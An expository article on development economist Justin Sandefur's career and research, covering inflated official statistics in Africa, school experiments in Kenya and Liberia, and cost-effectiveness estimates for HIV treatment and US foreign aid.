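# Justin Sandefur: the career and research of a development economist

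## Oxford, Tanzania and the quality of African statistics

As a development economist, Justin Sandefur studies why some countries are poor and what might make them richer. He directs the Global Growth Fund at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He joined from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington and London that studies how rich countries' policies affect poor ones. His best-known research is on whether school reforms that succeed in a small experiment still succeed when a government runs them, and on the reliability of official numbers on schooling, health and prices in Africa.

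Sandefur took a doctorate in economics at Oxford and worked there as a research officer at the Centre for the Study of African Economies. From 2008 to 2010 he advised the Tanzanian government on a new household survey, according to *Justin Sandefur*, his profile at RISE, a research programme on school systems. He joined CGD in 2011 and announced on Bluesky on 18 May 2025 that he had just finished his last week there, after fourteen years (Sandefur 2025). His present employer, Coefficient Giving, lists visiting professorships at Georgetown and Peking universities on its staff page, *Justin Sandefur*.

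### Small firms and village banks in Ghana

Sandefur's doctoral thesis appears to be *Essays on Labour and Credit Markets in Africa* (2007). One catalogue leaves the author's name blank, but the thesis's second chapter has the same subject, dates and figures as a paper he released through the Oxford centre three years later.

That chapter examines why Ghana's manufacturing firms shrank while its economy grew. In *On the Evolution of the Firm Size Distribution in an African Economy*, Sandefur (2010) found that the average firm went from 19 employees in 1987 to 9 in 2003, although the economy had grown steadily after liberalisation began in 1983. This was surprising because economists usually associate a large informal sector, with its many tiny businesses, with poverty and a bad business climate. Sandefur followed Ghanaian firms over 17 years and traced most of the change to new firms, which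 started small and generally stayed small. Lack of credit explained only part of this pattern. In Europe and America, growth within existing firms matters more.

Another chapter examined an experimental village-banking programme in western Ghana in the mid-1990s. People who choose to take small loans may already differ from their neighbours, so comparing the two groups can confuse the effect of the loan with the characteristics of the borrower. The thesis reported large gains in business income and food security. It also found that better-off households in the village took up most of the places, and that the gains were a one-time increase with no lasting rise in growth.

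The cleanest remedy for this problem is a randomized trial, in which researchers assign a programme by lottery so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to it. Sandefur later ran such trials on land titles in Tanzania, on conflict resolution in Liberia and, most prominently, in schools. Because tests use different scales, economists report the results of school trials in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle to ahead of about 58% of pupils.

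The last part of the thesis added Tanzania, using new data on the incomes of wage workers and the self-employed in Ghanaian and Tanzanian cities to estimate how much education and experience raise earnings. Estimates that ignored the difference between wage work and self-employment greatly exaggerated the value of skills, particularly in Tanzania. Sandefur also worked with the economist Francis Teal on a 2008 paper about whether apprenticeships pay off in Ghana.

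### The Tanzania National Panel Survey

Sandefur's job in Tanzania was to help set up the National Panel Survey, which the government wanted for monitoring farm production and movement in and out of poverty. Open Philanthropy's profile *Justin Sandefur* describes him as a resident adviser. An ordinary household survey draws a new sample each time, so two rounds may show that a third of the population was poor in both years, but not whether the same families were poor. In a panel survey, interviewers return to the same households, so they can see who escaped poverty, who fell into it, and what happened to the harvest in between.

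The survey's detail limited its coverage. In the slides for *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Amanda Glassman, a colleague at CGD, later compared it with Tanzania's other sources on farming. The panel survey reached about 250 villages every two years, with a questionnaire of about 100 pages. A sample census of agriculture reached about 2,500 villages every five years, with about 25 pages. The routine reporting system for agriculture covered about 10,000 villages every year. This system produces administrative data, the kind of figures that schools, clinics and local offices report to a ministry without surveying households. Because such data are frequent and cover nearly everywhere, officials can use them to decide which district gets what, while a sample of 250 villages is too small for that purpose.

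Donor funding complicated Tanzania's choice of how to measure poverty. Donors supplied 54 percent of the national statistics office's budget under its most recent national plan, according to *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), a Center for Global Development working-group report that Sandefur co-wrote. Some funders wanted Tanzania to use a standard questionnaire from other countries, which would have ended a technically sound national series almost 20 years long. The two sides compromised by keeping both the standard questionnaire and the national series.

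Sandefur made this a general complaint in *Seeing Like a State in Africa*, a 2013 blog post for the Center for Global Development. He argued that donors pay for surveys that compare countries, while a Kenyan official needs to know which schools lack textbooks. He stopped short of proposing to drop the surveys and strengthen the ministries' own records, because those records looked wrong in a consistent direction.

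### How a payment rule bends a number

Sandefur and Glassman (2014) set out to explain that direction in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*. They argue, there and in the *Journal of Development Studies* in 2015, that reported numbers rise faster than real ones when a funder cannot observe the result it wants, such as a vaccinated child or a pupil in class, and so pays according to a count. The people who produce the count receive the money, or work for those who do, and checks on their figures are weak. Parents answering a household survey gain nothing from exaggerating, so a gap opens between the survey figures and the reported ones.

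The authors focused on whether the gap widened after the payment rule changed. A constant gap proves little because it may come from different definitions. For instance, a school counts the children on its register, while an interviewer may ask who attended last week.

They described two ways this can happen. A government may mislead its foreign donors, or its own schools or field officers may mislead the government.

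### Vaccines at $20 a child

The example of misled donors was Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. From 2000 it offered eligible governments $20 for each additional child who received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). It based the payments on the countries' own reports. It offered no such reward for measles vaccination, though largely the same health workers gave and recorded both vaccines.

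Measles therefore served as a control. Building on earlier work by Lim and others, Sandefur and Glassman gathered 91 surveys from 41 African countries and estimated an equation of this form:

ΔOfficial = β₀ + β₁ ΔSurvey + β₂ After2000 + β₃ DTP3 + β₄ (After2000 × DTP3) + error

Here Δ is the change in a country's coverage rate over time. "Official" is the rate in the World Health Organization's figures, and "Survey" is the rate in the Demographic and Health Surveys, a standard set of household surveys. The term β₁ accounts for real improvement, β₂ for anything that altered all reporting after 2000, and β₃ for anything permanently different about DTP3. The term β₄ then measures the extra rise in official DTP3 figures that began with the payments.

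In official data, DTP3 coverage was 13 percent higher after 2000. This increase was 4.6 percent larger than in surveys, and the discrepancy grew 2.3 percent more for DTP3 than for measles. In a comparison of changes over time instead of levels, the DTP3 discrepancy grew 4.5 percent a year faster. In *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a Center for Global Development blog post, Sandefur and his co-author summarized the error as a 5 percent overestimate of coverage.

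The measles comparison makes this result persuasive, since general sloppiness in clinics should have affected both vaccines. But the surveys are also imperfect, because many mothers have no vaccination card and answer from memory. A table in *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* shows how much this can matter: a 2010 survey in Nigeria put DTP3 coverage at 68 percent, with 43 of those points based on recall, and a different survey a year later put it at 45 percent. Memory is also worse for vaccines that take several doses, so recall error affects DTP3 more than measles. That error could explain the result only if it had changed around 2000. The working group accepted that Gavi's payments probably did not cause most of the errors in health records. Errors also arise because clinics count doses they sent out instead of doses they gave, and officials divide by out-of-date population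 figures.

Exaggerated figures do not rule out real improvement. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (2019) used only household surveys and estimated that DTP coverage rose by 8.2 percentage points in Gavi-eligible countries, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 14.0. But Sandefur's own follow-up, *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (2015), written with Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, compared countries on either side of Gavi's income cut-off and found no gain for cheap, existing vaccines. This comparison is informative about middle-income countries near the cut-off, and the poorest countries may have done better.

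### Kenya's missing pupils

Kenya was the main example of a misled government. In 2003 it abolished fees in public primary schools and replaced them with central grants for each pupil, so head teachers who reported more pupils received more money and teachers. The ministry's figures showed enrolment climbing, but household surveys showed no rise.

Sandefur and Glassman's slides give net enrolment, the percentage of primary-age children in primary school, from both sources. The last column is the official change minus the survey change, in percentage points.

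| Country and years | Fees abolished | Official rate | Survey rate | Gap in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | 2003 | 56.4 to 74.2 | 82.3 to 78.7 | 21.4 |
| Kenya, 2003–2008 | 2003 | 74.2 to 82.0 | 78.7 to 78.7 | 7.8 |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | 2003 | 81.9 to 98.7 | 85.4 to 87.3 | 15.0 |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | 2001 | 49.3 to 86.2 | 35.0 to 73.1 | −1.2 |

The Kenyan figures have more than one possible explanation. The official rate was far below the survey rate in 1998 and still below it in 2003, but had passed it by 2008. Inflated headcounts would produce this pattern, but so, at least in part, would the ministry starting to count pupils it had previously missed. Tanzania is a harder case for the theory. Its official rate exceeded the survey rate by about 14 percentage points before fees ended and about 13 afterwards, so whatever inflated the Tanzanian figures began before the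 change.

Averages across Africa support the argument more strongly. Official enrolment growth exceeded survey growth in 15 of the 21 African periods compared, by 3.1 points on average, with no similar pattern outside Africa. Data from 46 surveys in 21 countries yielded an estimate that the end of fees sped up official enrolment growth by about 10 points more than survey growth, based on 21 periods in 14 countries. The corresponding estimate for the level of enrolment was about 5 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

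Some Kenyan schools did see a surge in demand when fees were abolished, but this does not show that the surveys missed a rise in total enrolment. Lucas and Mbiti (2012) describe Olympic Primary, which had about 1,700 pupils in 2002 and where 3,000 new ones sought places in the first year without fees. Those children may already have been enrolled elsewhere, and other pupils were leaving. *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?*, which Sandefur co-wrote with Bold, Kimenyi and others, found no increase in net public enrolment and a large shift into private schools, as richer families left when poorer pupils arrived. This makes the official increase harder to believe, because private schools often fail to report, so the shift should have lowered the ministry's figures.

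Survey results also depend on which children are counted and when. The Population Reference Bureau's *Some Kenyan Children Are Not in School Despite Free Primary Education* used the same Demographic and Health Surveys and found that enrolment among six-year-olds rose between 1998 and 2008/09. Children may have started school earlier, which would leave the rate for the whole age group flat. Barakat (2016) showed that a survey's timing can significantly change how researchers should interpret its school figures. These issues do not eliminate a gap of 21 points, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three.

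### Prices, and what to do

For a third comparison, Sandefur returned to Tanzania. Between 2000 and 2007 the official consumer price index rose 5.7 percent a year, while prices from household survey data rose 9.8 percent. If the survey is right, income per person grew 1.8 percent a year rather than 4.2, and the share of people below the dollar-a-day line fell by about 3 points rather than 17. The motive is much less clear here. Governments dislike high inflation figures, but statisticians usually collect official prices in towns. The working group also accepted that honest mistakes or differences in method could explain a similar gap in Cameroon.

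Sandefur and Glassman argued against donors paying for more surveys and ignoring the ministries, because a government with good surveys and bad records can monitor its schools but cannot run them. They asked for "incentive compatibility", meaning rules under which people do not gain from false reports. They also suggested that ministries audit the reports they receive using surveys with larger samples, broken down by locality and linked to visits to schools and clinics. The working group added that governments should pay for more of their own statistics and free the statistics offices from ministerial control. It counted only 12 autonomous offices among the African Union's 54 members.

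It also proposed that donors pay statistics offices for progress on the coverage and accuracy of their data. This is a slightly odd recommendation alongside the Gavi results, and it could work only if someone outside the office judges the accuracy. Morten Jerven, who wrote *Poor Numbers*, a book on African economic statistics, was more suspicious of the approach. In *Evidence Based Policy or Policy Based Evidence?*, published in *Humanity*, he cited the Kenyan case as a warning against paying for results wherever the payment can corrupt the evidence, and urged donors to invest in data collection itself.

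Kenya has since moved to a newer school data system, and at least one critic complains that it counts too few pupils rather than too many. *Nemis flaws*, an opinion piece in The Standard, claims that the system loses pupils whom schools have entered, so head teachers receive less money than their classrooms need.

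## School experiments in Kenya and Liberia

Sandefur's work on schools began at Oxford and continued at CGD, where he became co-director of the education programme. Much of it concerns external validity, or how far a result from one place or implementer holds for another. A ministry that copies a charity's successful idea has to use its own payroll and inspectors, under scrutiny from a national teachers' union.

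### Contract teachers in Kenya

At the start of 2011 Kenya's education ministry reported a shortage of 61,000 primary teachers. Qualified graduates were waiting for jobs, but the government had frozen net hiring, so many schools relied on informal teachers paid by parents. In the schools that Sandefur and his colleagues studied, these teachers earned about $56 a month, compared with $261 for civil-service teachers. In 2009 the government had announced a cheaper remedy, giving schools money to hire teachers on short contracts. Contract teachers have a reason to turn up because the school can decline to renew their contracts. Trials in India and western Kenya had found that pupils learned more with such teachers. One aim of the new study, according to the International Growth Centre's *Scaling-up Education Reforms in Kenya*, was to find out whether western Kenya was unusual.

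*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized trial in 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces. The researchers sorted similar schools into groups of three and randomly assigned one school in each group to receive no extra teacher, one to receive a contract teacher managed by the education ministry, and one to receive a contract teacher managed by World Vision, an international charity. The contracts had the same terms under both managers and ran from June 2010 to October 2011, when a single survey team tested pupils in mathematics and English at all the schools.

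Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under World Vision and did not rise under the ministry, but this difference depends on how the researchers adjusted for pre-trial scores. The table shows gains, in standard deviations, relative to schools with no extra teacher.

| Adjustment | World Vision | Ministry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| For each school's average score in 2009 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
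| Each school compared with itself over time | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The adjustment matters because the ministry's schools started about 0.1 standard deviations ahead of World Vision's, so similar final scores meant the ministry's schools had made less progress. The researchers had made the draw with coloured balls from bags. They found no sign of tampering and treated the head start as bad luck. Correcting for a chance difference like this is normal practice, but a gap that appears only after the correction is weaker evidence than the contrast between 0.18 and zero suggests.

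To explain the gap, Bold and colleagues compared the teachers hired by the ministry and World Vision. The ministry's teachers had slightly more education, and two-thirds of them were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, compared with 37 percent of World Vision's. Neither difference was associated with smaller gains in test scores, but late pay was. The ministry paid its teachers three months late on average and World Vision two, and each extra month of delay was associated with a loss in test scores equal to about a third of the gap.

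The researchers gave more weight to a political explanation. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for the results. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, sued, and eventually went on strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the ministry could easily have expected to be made permanent next, which would have given them less reason to worry about losing their temporary jobs.

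Interviews after the trial fit this account. Almost 40 percent of the ministry's teachers said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of World Vision's. In the ministry's schools, gains were 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000. World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attributed about half of the gap to the political backlash. That figure is tentative, because they interviewed only 111 teachers and the union did not visit schools at random.

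Some schools in the trial also offered teachers $121 a month instead of $67, some trained parents and other committee members to supervise the teacher, and some let the committee hire the teacher. Under the ministry, the combination of higher pay, a trained committee and central hiring raised scores by about 0.53 standard deviations. Only four schools had that combination, so the estimate is unreliable, but it is still a reason not to conclude that the Kenyan government was incapable of running such a programme. When the government expanded the scheme, it dropped the committee training, and the combination in the trial closest to the expanded scheme had produced the worst results of those tested under the ministry.

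### A weaker study from the right country

If the same contract can produce different results under two managers in the same country, a result from another continent is an even less reliable guide. Lant Pritchett, an economist then also at CGD, and Sandefur developed this concern into a general argument in *Context Matters for Size* (2013). The paper was partly a response to a 2008 proposal by the economists Banerjee and He that the World Bank should lend only for interventions that rigorous studies had shown to work. The proposed list included smaller classes because of a study in Israel. Researchers who applied the Israeli study's method in Bolivia found a similar benefit, but in Bangladesh pupils in larger classes appeared to do better.

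The alternative to a trial is an observational study, which compares pupils who happen to be in small and large classes. Its estimate has two parts:

observational estimate = true effect + selection bias

The bias is the same as with the village-bank borrowers in Ghana. Here, ambitious parents may crowd into the best schools, which makes large classes look good. Observational estimates of the effect of class size vary widely between countries. A ministry that replaces its own estimate with one from a foreign trial therefore assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere and only the bias varies. Pritchett and Sandefur objected that people rarely state this assumption, let alone defend it. The bias depends on how families choose schools and how schools choose pupils, and there is no obvious reason why these should differ between countries while the effect of a smaller class stays the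 same.

They then asked which mistake is larger, using the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

error of a local observational study = sampling error + (selection bias)²

error of a trial from elsewhere = sampling error + variance of the true effect between places

Their simplest case concerns class size in India. A randomized trial there implied that ten more pupils in a class raised test scores by 0.064 standard deviations, while an ordinary comparison of Indian classes gave an increase of 0.027. If the trial was right, the local comparison was off by 0.037, a squared error of 0.0014. A famous trial in Tennessee had estimated that ten more pupils lowered scores by 0.27. Applied to India, that estimate would be off by 0.334, a squared error of 0.112, which is about 80 times as large.

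The example is fragile. The Indian trial tested remedial teaching, and it changed class sizes only because an assistant took the twenty weakest pupils out of the room for half the day. Its estimate for the pupils who stayed behind was statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet the calculation uses it as the true effect. If the true Indian effect were instead −0.05, roughly what a similar trial found in Kenya, the squared errors would be about 0.006 for the local comparison and 0.048 for Tennessee. The local study's squared error would still be smaller, but only by a factor of eight. Pritchett and Sandefur called the exercise illustrative because very few places have both kinds of estimate.

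They found the same pattern for private schools. In Chile the estimated effect of private schooling was about −0.1 standard deviations whether or not researchers allowed for the sorting of pupils, while the estimate for Kenya was +0.98. In *Let's Take the Con out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, Pritchett (2021) calculated that, for private schools, relying only on rigorous evidence produced errors three times as large as using each country's own biased estimate. Pritchett and Sandefur extended the comparison to microcredit and migration in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*. Local observational evidence again did better than a trial from elsewhere, although its advantage shrank as researchers repeated the trial in more places.

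Defenders of trials accepted part of this. Galiani (2013), in *Comments to Context Matters for Size by L. Pritchett and J. Sandefur*, agreed that experiments alone cannot guide policy and that all the evidence should count, but expected less agreement on how to combine it. An essay in Boston Review responded more directly to critics who want to see an intervention succeed in a dozen settings before anyone changes policy, calling their demand "an argument for doing more randomized studies, not fewer."

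Pritchett and Sandefur would not disagree, since they wanted far more trials, run inside the organisations that would use the results. The disagreement is about what to do while there are only one or two trials. It also matters how much of the variation between trials is real. VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* covers seven trials whose results seemed to differ from country to country. The economist Rachael Meager analysed them together and estimated that about 60 percent of the apparent variation was sampling noise. A policymaker who looks at the raw spread of results will therefore tend to overestimate how much context matters, at least for microcredit. The effects of class size and private schooling may vary more, because they depend on how good the existing schools are.

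### Private operators in Liberia

In 2016 the Liberian government handed the management of 93 public primary schools to eight private organisations, some of them companies and some charities. Liberia's schools were in a terrible state. Only a quarter of adult women who had finished primary school could read a complete sentence. The plan was so controversial that the government agreed to choose the schools by lottery, as Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz explained in *Can Outsourcing Improve Liberia's schools?*

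The operators and the government agreed on 185 suitable schools. The researchers paired similar schools within each operator's list and randomly chose one from each pair for the programme. They sampled children from the previous year's enrolment lists and followed them wherever they went, so that an operator could not raise its average by picking better pupils. If an operator turned a child away, that child still counted towards the operator's result.

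*Outsourcing Education* (Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz, 2020) reports that after one year, pupils from the programme's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in both English and mathematics. Innovations for Poverty Action (2017), the research organisation that collected the data, described this as 60 percent more learning than in ordinary public schools. On unannounced visits, surveyors also found more teachers present in the programme's schools, about 60 percent compared with 40 percent in ordinary schools.

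Operators also received $50 per pupil on top of the roughly $50 that the government already spent, and their schools gained an average of 2.6 teachers, many of them fresh from training colleges. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of private management, money and staff, and cannot show what better management would have done alone.

Some operators also raised far more money themselves. Spending in the first year averaged roughly $300 per pupil and exceeded $600 at the most expensive operators. In *Outsourcing Service Delivery in a Fragile State* (2019), an earlier draft of their paper, Romero and colleagues calculated a gain of 0.44 standard deviations per $100. That figure depends on the assumption that every operator would eventually spend only the official $50 per pupil. At the first-year average, the gain would be about 0.07 standard deviations per $100.

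The largest operator, Bridge International Academies, is a for-profit company that gives teachers scripted lessons on tablets. Its separate agreement with the government, made outside the competitive tender, let it cap classes at a lower number than other operators could. Bridge removed pupils from crowded schools and replaced 74 percent of the existing teachers. Most of the removed pupils found places in other public schools nearby. The contract allowed this, and Bridge's results were good, but the company had shifted part of its problem onto other schools, and the trial could not measure the harm to those schools.

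In 2018 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a co-founder of More Than Me, a charity that ran six of the schools, had raped thirty or more girls before the programme began, and that the charity had concealed the extent of the abuse. A court had also found the board chair of another operator, the Youth Movement for Collective Action, guilty of raping a teenage boy. The government had chosen organisations it thought shared its aims instead of trying to write a contract that covered everything, so it relied heavily on judging their character correctly.

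### The Liberian schools after three years

The gains levelled off, although there were good reasons to expect them to grow as operators learned the job and the government revised the contracts. Romero and Sandefur (2019), in *Beyond Short-term Learning Gains*, found effects of 0.16 standard deviations in English and 0.21 in mathematics after three years. These averages include the two-thirds of the original pupils who were no longer in a programme school. For a child who stayed all three years, the estimated effects were 0.26 and 0.35, still far less than three times the first-year gain. By then the programme schools' advantage in teacher attendance had also shrunk, from 20 percentage points to about 7.

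The programme also caused some children to leave school. The dropout rate was 3.3 percentage points higher among pupils from its schools than among pupils elsewhere, 15 percent of whom dropped out. Bridge accounted for most of this increase, which was largest among older pupils and girls. More girls reported leaving because of pregnancy, perhaps because operators enforced a national rule that excluded pregnant pupils. Bridge had also taken over classrooms and teachers from secondary schools on three of its sites, which effectively closed those schools.

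The effects differed greatly between operators, which the averages don't show. Each operator ran a small experiment with its own paired schools, and the table gives the effects on the original pupils after three years.

| Operator | Schools assigned | Test scores (standard deviations) | Still in any school (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge International Academies | 23 | 0.35 | −6.5 |
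| BRAC | 20 | 0.06 | −1.1 |
| Omega Schools | 19 | −0.08 | −4.8 |
| Street Child | 12 | 0.29 | −0.4 |
| More Than Me | 6 | 0.42 | −3.8 |
| Rising Academies | 5 | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| Youth Movement for Collective Action | 4 | 0.42 | −0.1 |
| Stella Maris | 4 | −0.04 | 3.2 |

Most of these figures are imprecise, and the schools differed between operators, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The test gains at Bridge and More Than Me are the most reliable results. Stella Maris never took control of its schools, but when the programme expanded, the government still gave it four more, along with 12 for More Than Me and 43 for Bridge. Some donors had tied their funding to particular operators, so the government had little power to reward good results or punish bad ones.

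The programme cut the share of pupils who said that teachers hit them from 51 percent to 46.4 percent. It did not significantly change sexual abuse by teachers. In an anonymous survey of pupils aged twelve and over, 3.6 percent of those from ordinary schools reported sex with a teacher.

Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, opposed the Liberian programme as a form of privatisation. Liberia had avoided one source of the Kenyan conflict, because its teachers remained unionised civil servants. But the extra teachers in programme schools support a narrower complaint, that the programme was unfair to other schools. It did not increase the country's supply of trained teachers, so its schools gained partly by leaving fewer for the rest. Its schools were also better off to begin with, and only 299 of Liberia's 2,619 public primary schools had met the entry criteria.

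Several operators responded to criticism of their costs by saying that start-up spending had inflated the first year's figures and that the cost per pupil would soon fall. The average had dropped to $119 by the third year, according to the operators' own accounts, but Bridge and More Than Me were still spending at least three times the $50 target.

### Comparing one test with another

An effect of 0.16 standard deviations is respectable for a school programme, but it gives little idea of how well the children can read, because standard deviations compare pupils only with others who took the same test. Poor countries often use different tests from rich ones. Among Liberian pupils who had been in first grade before the programme, those in programme schools could read about 15 words a minute three years later, compared with 11 in ordinary schools. A child needs to read 45 to 60 words a minute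 to understand a simple passage, and third-graders in Minnesota read 114.

Sandefur and Dev Patel, who had been a research assistant on the Liberian trial, tackled this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for Human Capital* (2020). They gave schoolchildren in the Indian state of Bihar a single exam made up of questions from several international and regional tests. Because the same children answered all the questions, they could work out which scores on different tests were equivalent and convert existing results from many countries to a common scale. On that scale, typical pupils in many poor countries scored near the very bottom of the range in rich countries. The conversion has its own external validity problem, because it assumes that the questions that were relatively hard for children in Bihar are also relatively hard for children in Senegal or Peru.

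## Aid, mortality estimates and the World Bank's rankings

In Liberia, the researchers divided the programme's test-score gains by its cost, which is a simple form of cost-effectiveness analysis. Health economists use the same kind of analysis to rank treatments by how much death and illness each dollar prevents. In 2023 Sandefur argued that this method had led economists to oppose what became one of America's most successful aid programmes.

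### HIV drugs and the aid budget

In the early 2000s most health economists thought donors should fund HIV prevention in Africa before treatment. Sandefur reviewed their advice in *How Economists got Africa's AIDS Epidemic Wrong*, an essay for the Center for Global Development. A 2002 article in the Lancet had estimated that condoms and safer blood transfusions could add a year of healthy life for as little as $1, while antiretroviral drugs would cost several hundred dollars to do the same. In 2006 a World Bank volume ranked the drugs 45th out of 60 interventions against major diseases. The economist Emily Oster wrote in Forbes in 2005 that treating HIV "doesn't pay", because spending the same money on prevention would save more lives.

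The American government paid for the drugs anyway. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years, enough to treat two million patients in Africa and the Caribbean. The programme, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), has saved millions of lives, and death rates in the countries it focused on fell within a few years. Its planners wanted to know whether the drugs worked and whether clinics in places like Uganda and Haiti could deliver them. They set health targets first and worked out the cost afterwards.

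Sandefur argued that the economists were wrong to treat the aid budget and the price of drugs as fixed. Bush described $10 billion of the $15 billion as new money. American foreign aid had stayed near $20 billion a year in real terms for half a century but rose to about $35 billion by the end of his presidency, although some of the increase went to rebuilding Iraq. In *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a longer version of the essay published in Asterisk, Sandefur added that Congress probably would not have given the new money to other health programmes. If so, the realistic alternative to PEPFAR was no programme.

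The price of a year's drug treatment fell from about $100,000 in 1993 to $20,000 in 1997 and, by Bush's optimistic figure, $300 in 2003. Nearly all of this fall came before PEPFAR had treated anyone, and PEPFAR did not switch to generic drugs until 2006. Kapstein and Busby (2011), in *Making Markets for Merit Goods*, credited competition from generic manufacturers and lower prices for poor countries, along with rising aid. Sandefur claimed only that PEPFAR may have helped.

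Sandefur's colleagues made the best defence of the original advice in *Did Economists Really Get Africa's AIDS Epidemic "Analytically Wrong"?* They pointed out that malaria prevention and childhood vaccines were also feasible and effective in 2003, and that nobody can know whether Bush could have raised new money for those instead. Donors' efforts later cut the prices of other products too, by 43 percent for pneumococcal vaccines and 90 percent for hepatitis C treatment. Analysts can include likely price cuts in their calculations if they do so for every option. The colleagues concluded that if PEPFAR was the best choice, its planners were lucky.

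They also noted that $5 billion of Bush's $15 billion was not new, which is a bigger problem for Sandefur than it seems. If that $5 billion would otherwise have gone to other health programmes, those programmes had to be less than three times as cost-effective as PEPFAR for its $15 billion to do more good. By the estimates of the time, the best of them were hundreds of times as cost-effective. So the fact that most of the money was new is not enough to answer Oster. Sandefur also has to rely on the fall in drug prices, or on his point that some programmes are easier to expand than others. Safer transfusions, for instance, probably could not have absorbed billions of dollars at $1 per year of healthy life.

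Treatment also commits future budgets, because patients need the drugs for life. Mead Over, another CGD economist, warned in 2010 that expanding treatment would probably leave PEPFAR less money for prevention.

### Lives saved by American aid

Sandefur still favored using cost-effectiveness analysis, and two years later he used it to defend the aid budget. In early 2025 the Trump administration paused foreign aid and began closing USAID, the main American aid agency. That March, in a post for the Center for Global Development, Sandefur and his colleague Charles Kenny estimated that American aid had been saving between 2.3 and 5.6 million lives a year, with 3.3 million as their preferred figure.

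They distinguished gross from net estimates. A gross estimate counts everyone kept alive by services that America paid for. A net estimate counts only those who would have died without American money, since other donors or the recipient country's government might have paid for some of the services instead.

| Area | US spending a year | Deaths averted a year (gross) | Cost per death averted | Alternative estimate of deaths averted |
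|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | $6.4 billion | 1,648,000 | $3,883 | 2,924,000 (net) |
| Tuberculosis | $0.7 billion | 306,000 | $2,150 | none |
| Malaria | $1.4 billion | 293,000 | $4,826 | 1,161,000 (net) |
| Vaccines | $1.0 billion | 502,000 | $2,059 | 19,000 (net) |
| Humanitarian and food aid | $9.8 billion | 549,000 | $17,835 | 9,000 (gross, food only) |

The gross column adds up to the preferred estimate of 3.3 million. Adding the lowest figure in each row gives the 2.3 million, and adding the highest gives 5.4 million, slightly less than the published upper limit.

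HIV accounts for half of the preferred total, and the calculation is short:

20.6 million people on US-funded drugs × 8% dying each year without them ≈ 1.65 million deaths averted

The 8 percent is a shortcut, calculated by dividing one by 12.5, because evidence shows that half of untreated patients survive for about 12.5 years. A constant yearly risk that killed half of a group in that time would be about 5.5 percent, which gives 1.1 million deaths. But many people on treatment have had the virus for years and, without treatment, would die sooner than the newly infected, so the true number could be higher or lower than 1.65 million.

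The net estimates for HIV and malaria are much larger than the gross ones, though a net estimate should normally be smaller. The net figures come from comparing death rates over time in countries with and without the American programmes. For malaria, the net figure is about twice the number of deaths averted each year by the whole world's progress against the disease since 2000. Kenny and Sandefur suggested that the programmes may have improved health care more generally, or that the estimates may be too high. They recommended taking the HIV figure "with a considerable grain of salt". Their explanation of the HIV figure also gives a cost of about $900 per death averted, which would imply seven million deaths averted a year, but their table uses $2,188.

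Vaccines show the opposite pattern. Their net figure is tiny, which fits Sandefur's earlier finding that Gavi's support did not raise coverage of cheap vaccines in countries near its income cut-off. The estimates for humanitarian aid are the least certain. The larger one is based on the assumption, which the authors called arbitrary, that everyone whom aid agencies "reached" received the equivalent of six months of good help. The smaller one includes only the effect of extra food on children's weight, and the authors thought it was far too low.

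### Deaths from the cuts

To estimate the harm from cutting aid, Kenny and Sandefur multiplied the lives saved per dollar by the dollars cut. The Center for Global Development published such an estimate for the White House's proposed 2026 budget, which would reduce HIV spending from $5.53 billion to $2.91 billion. Dividing that cut by $3,883, the estimated cost per life saved, gives about 676,000 deaths a year. Including the other programmes brought the total to 973,000.

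This total includes almost no deaths from cuts to humanitarian aid. The calculation used the food-only estimate of $1.1 million per life, so a cut of $6.3 billion added fewer than 6,000 deaths. At $17,835 per life, the same cut would have added about 355,000 deaths, for a total of 1.3 million.

Kenny and Sandefur's December 2025 update for the Center for Global Development (2025) examined what the government had actually spent. It used the $17,800 figure for humanitarian aid, so it is not directly comparable with the budget estimate. The fall in money paid out in fiscal year 2025 implied about 510,000 deaths compared with 2023, or a million compared with 2024. The fall in new commitments, which affect later spending, implied 670,000 or 1.6 million, so the choice of comparison year affected the estimates about as much as anything in the medical evidence.

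All of these figures assume that each dollar cut would have saved as many lives as the average dollar. There will be fewer deaths if officials protect the most effective programmes, and there may be more if they cut chaotically, because clinics run out of drugs and experienced staff leave. The estimates also leave out replacement funding, which was limited. Nigeria quickly added $200 million to its health budget, but American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million.

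Observed deaths would be a better test, but the closures damaged the systems that would have counted them. At the time of the update, the website of the American malaria programme was down and PEPFAR had released no recent monitoring data. There were reports of more deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria, Somalia and the Rohingya refugee camps, and from malaria in northern Cameroon. These reports support the claim that people died because of the cuts, but they cannot show how many. Kenny and Sandefur said that any total would be "guesswork" without better data.

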